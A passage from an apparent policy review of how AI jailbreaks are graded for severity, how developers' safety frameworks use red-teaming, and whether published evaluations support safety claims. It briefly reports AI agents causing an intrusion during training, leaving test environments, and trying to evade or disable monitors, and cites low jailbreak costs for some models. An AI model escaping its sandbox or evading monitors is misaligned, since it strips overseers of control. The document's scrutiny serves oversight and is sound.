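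The sum of the ratings gives a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 ("critical"). Each level should be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the grader stops there and assigns CJS-0. Otherwise the sum sets a minimum level, which graders may raise but not lower. They might raise it if the model has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, if no repair is possible soon, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another.

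Capability gain depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell just before then would have scored high on this measure, but it would score zero now because every scanner detects the flaw.

By this standard, the Amazon finding about Fable 5 would be CJS-0 if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in the report. With the scale, Anthropic and the government would at least have known to check the capability gain, but they could still have disagreed about it, so the scale wouldn't have settled their argument.

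If the moving baseline counts a jailbroken rival as an existing tool, poor safeguards at one company lower the severity of jailbreaks at all the others. The uplift model has the same problem, because its world "without the assistant" still contains the rivals. Each developer could then truthfully say that its own model adds little, while attackers use whichever model is easiest to break. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports how much it would cost to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test, but an attacker could break those of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300, a hundredth of what Clymer and colleagues' novice can spend.

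In an AI Frontiers article, Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the shared scale and want other developers to adopt it for other dangers too, such as biological weapons. Their main objection is that developers currently grade reports themselves, often by rules they don't publish. A company that advertises how well its model withstood testing has a reason to rate a successful jailbreak as minor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave recommend appeals to an independent expert and, later, an outside body that grades all reports. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he knows the process well but might also benefit from more outside testing.

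*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes giving the task to the US government. It would rate jailbreaks on universality, depth, unlocks (how dangerous the released content is) and diffusion (how many people can obtain the method). Depth is the most useful addition because it distinguishes a jailbreak that works for one answer from one that keeps working while an agent carries out a long task. Anthropic's draft has no separate rating for this.

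The Frontier Model Forum published a later version of the scale, version 1.0, in November. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reports that it rates a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on four criteria and is open for comment until 21 December. It resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to grade software flaws. Kumari, in *Explained*, says that it covers attempts to bypass cybersecurity safeguards and that the Forum's members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A common scale makes it harder for a company to invent a standard that suits it, but doesn't ensure that the grading is independent.

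### What the companies' own rules require

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* comes closest to the scheme of Clymer and colleagues. Under its 2025 version, the company prepares a safety case when a model reaches a capability level that the framework calls critical for misuse. An internal governance body must find the case adequate before general release, and the company updates the case afterwards as red-teaming continues.

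The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts models by capability. Before releasing a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field, OpenAI needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. For "Critical" capability, it needs them during development as well. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence about the safeguards, and the company's leaders make the decision.

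The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required red-teaming of its more capable models to show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get seriously dangerous help consistently. According to *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026), the April 2026 version commits the company to public risk reports with as few redactions as possible and to private versions for outside reviewers. Anthropic has also promised the US government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release. The post in which Anthropic makes this promise doesn't mention giving them a veto over the release.

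All three companies thus use safeguard tests as evidence for a judgement. None of their rules appears to set a minimum number of expert hours or a maximum attack success rate, whereas AISI's thresholds would. A fixed number could be wrong, or the company could train its safeguards to meet it. But without one, the company that wants to sell the model also decides, after seeing the results, whether they are good enough.

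A developer may need a safety case long before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, addresses training, the stage at which the company's own agents caused trouble that summer. The danger during training comes from the model, so a safety case can't rely on assumptions about the patience of novice attackers. After the Hugging Face intrusion, a convincing argument would need evidence that agents can't leave their test environment, that a monitor would detect it if they did, and that staff would then stop the run. Kumari reports that OpenAI has begun to collect some of this evidence. In October 2026 the company described testing its monitors on recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by agents to evade or disable them.

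### Do published evaluations support the claims?

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) examines reports in which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic concluded that models weren't dangerously capable. Stein-Perlman found that the companies usually didn't explain how the conclusion followed from the results. For example, OpenAI's o3 matched or substantially outperformed human experts in three of four biology tests. OpenAI still concluded that o3 was below its "High" threshold, and didn't say what result would have led to a different conclusion.

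He also found signs that weak testing had made models look less capable than they were. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better methods, the score on one set of tasks rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind raised a model's score on an AI research test from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by counting several attempts instead of one.

Stein-Perlman says he cherry-picked his examples of weak testing, and the reports he examined are more than a year old. They also concern capabilities, not safeguards. But a control safety case uses capability tests to estimate what attackers could do with an unprotected model, so if those tests underestimate this, the calculated uplift will also be too low.

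Claims about safeguards have similar problems. The model card for Fable 5, quoted by SC Media, describes breaking the model's cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult", though not impossible. According to CNAS, the same card reports that AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to agents' longer tasks within days. Both statements can be true, because AISI's testers are far better at jailbreaking than most attackers. But a reader who saw only the first statement wouldn't know for whom it was difficult, and would probably not guess that anyone had developed a jailbreak within hours.

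Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that this is a general pattern, in which the most consequential claims are often the hardest to check. They count red-teaming summaries among the worst cases, because developers almost never publish the test protocol or the reasons for the threshold. They also cite a 2025 index of developer transparency in which the average score was 40 out of 100. Their paper is a position paper that draws largely on other people's measurements.

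One proposal ties the strength of a safety claim to how much of the evidence others can examine. If anyone can rerun the test, the claim gets full weight. If publishing the material would help attackers, independent reviewers can examine it in confidence, and the claim gets strong but qualified support. If nobody outside the company can see the evidence, the company may mention the result as context but may not use it to justify a release. The proposal covers papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so it wouldn't bind companies' own model cards, though developers could follow the same principle when writing them.

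| Evidence | Strongest sentence a developer may write from it |
|---|---|
| 520 independent, randomly chosen harmful requests, with no failures | "With 95% confidence, this version fails on less than 0.6% of requests from the same source." |
| 1,000 hours of adaptive attacks, with no universal jailbreak | "These testers, with this access and these tools, found no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours." |
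| A repair that blocks a reported jailbreak | "This method now fails at the stated rate. We haven't measured how long it takes to find another." |
| Two layers that each miss 10% of the same attacks | "Together they miss at most 10% of these attacks." |
| A month of monitoring, with no confirmed misuse | "We found no misuse in the traffic we could read, with a process that catches 60% of planted cases." |
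| A proof about the system's design | "No input of this kind can cause this action while these assumptions hold." |
| A safety case with an uplift model | "On these estimates, the added risk stays below our threshold if we respond to new jailbreaks within a month." |
| Tests that nobody outside the company may examine | "We ran further tests, but we don't offer them as grounds for release." |
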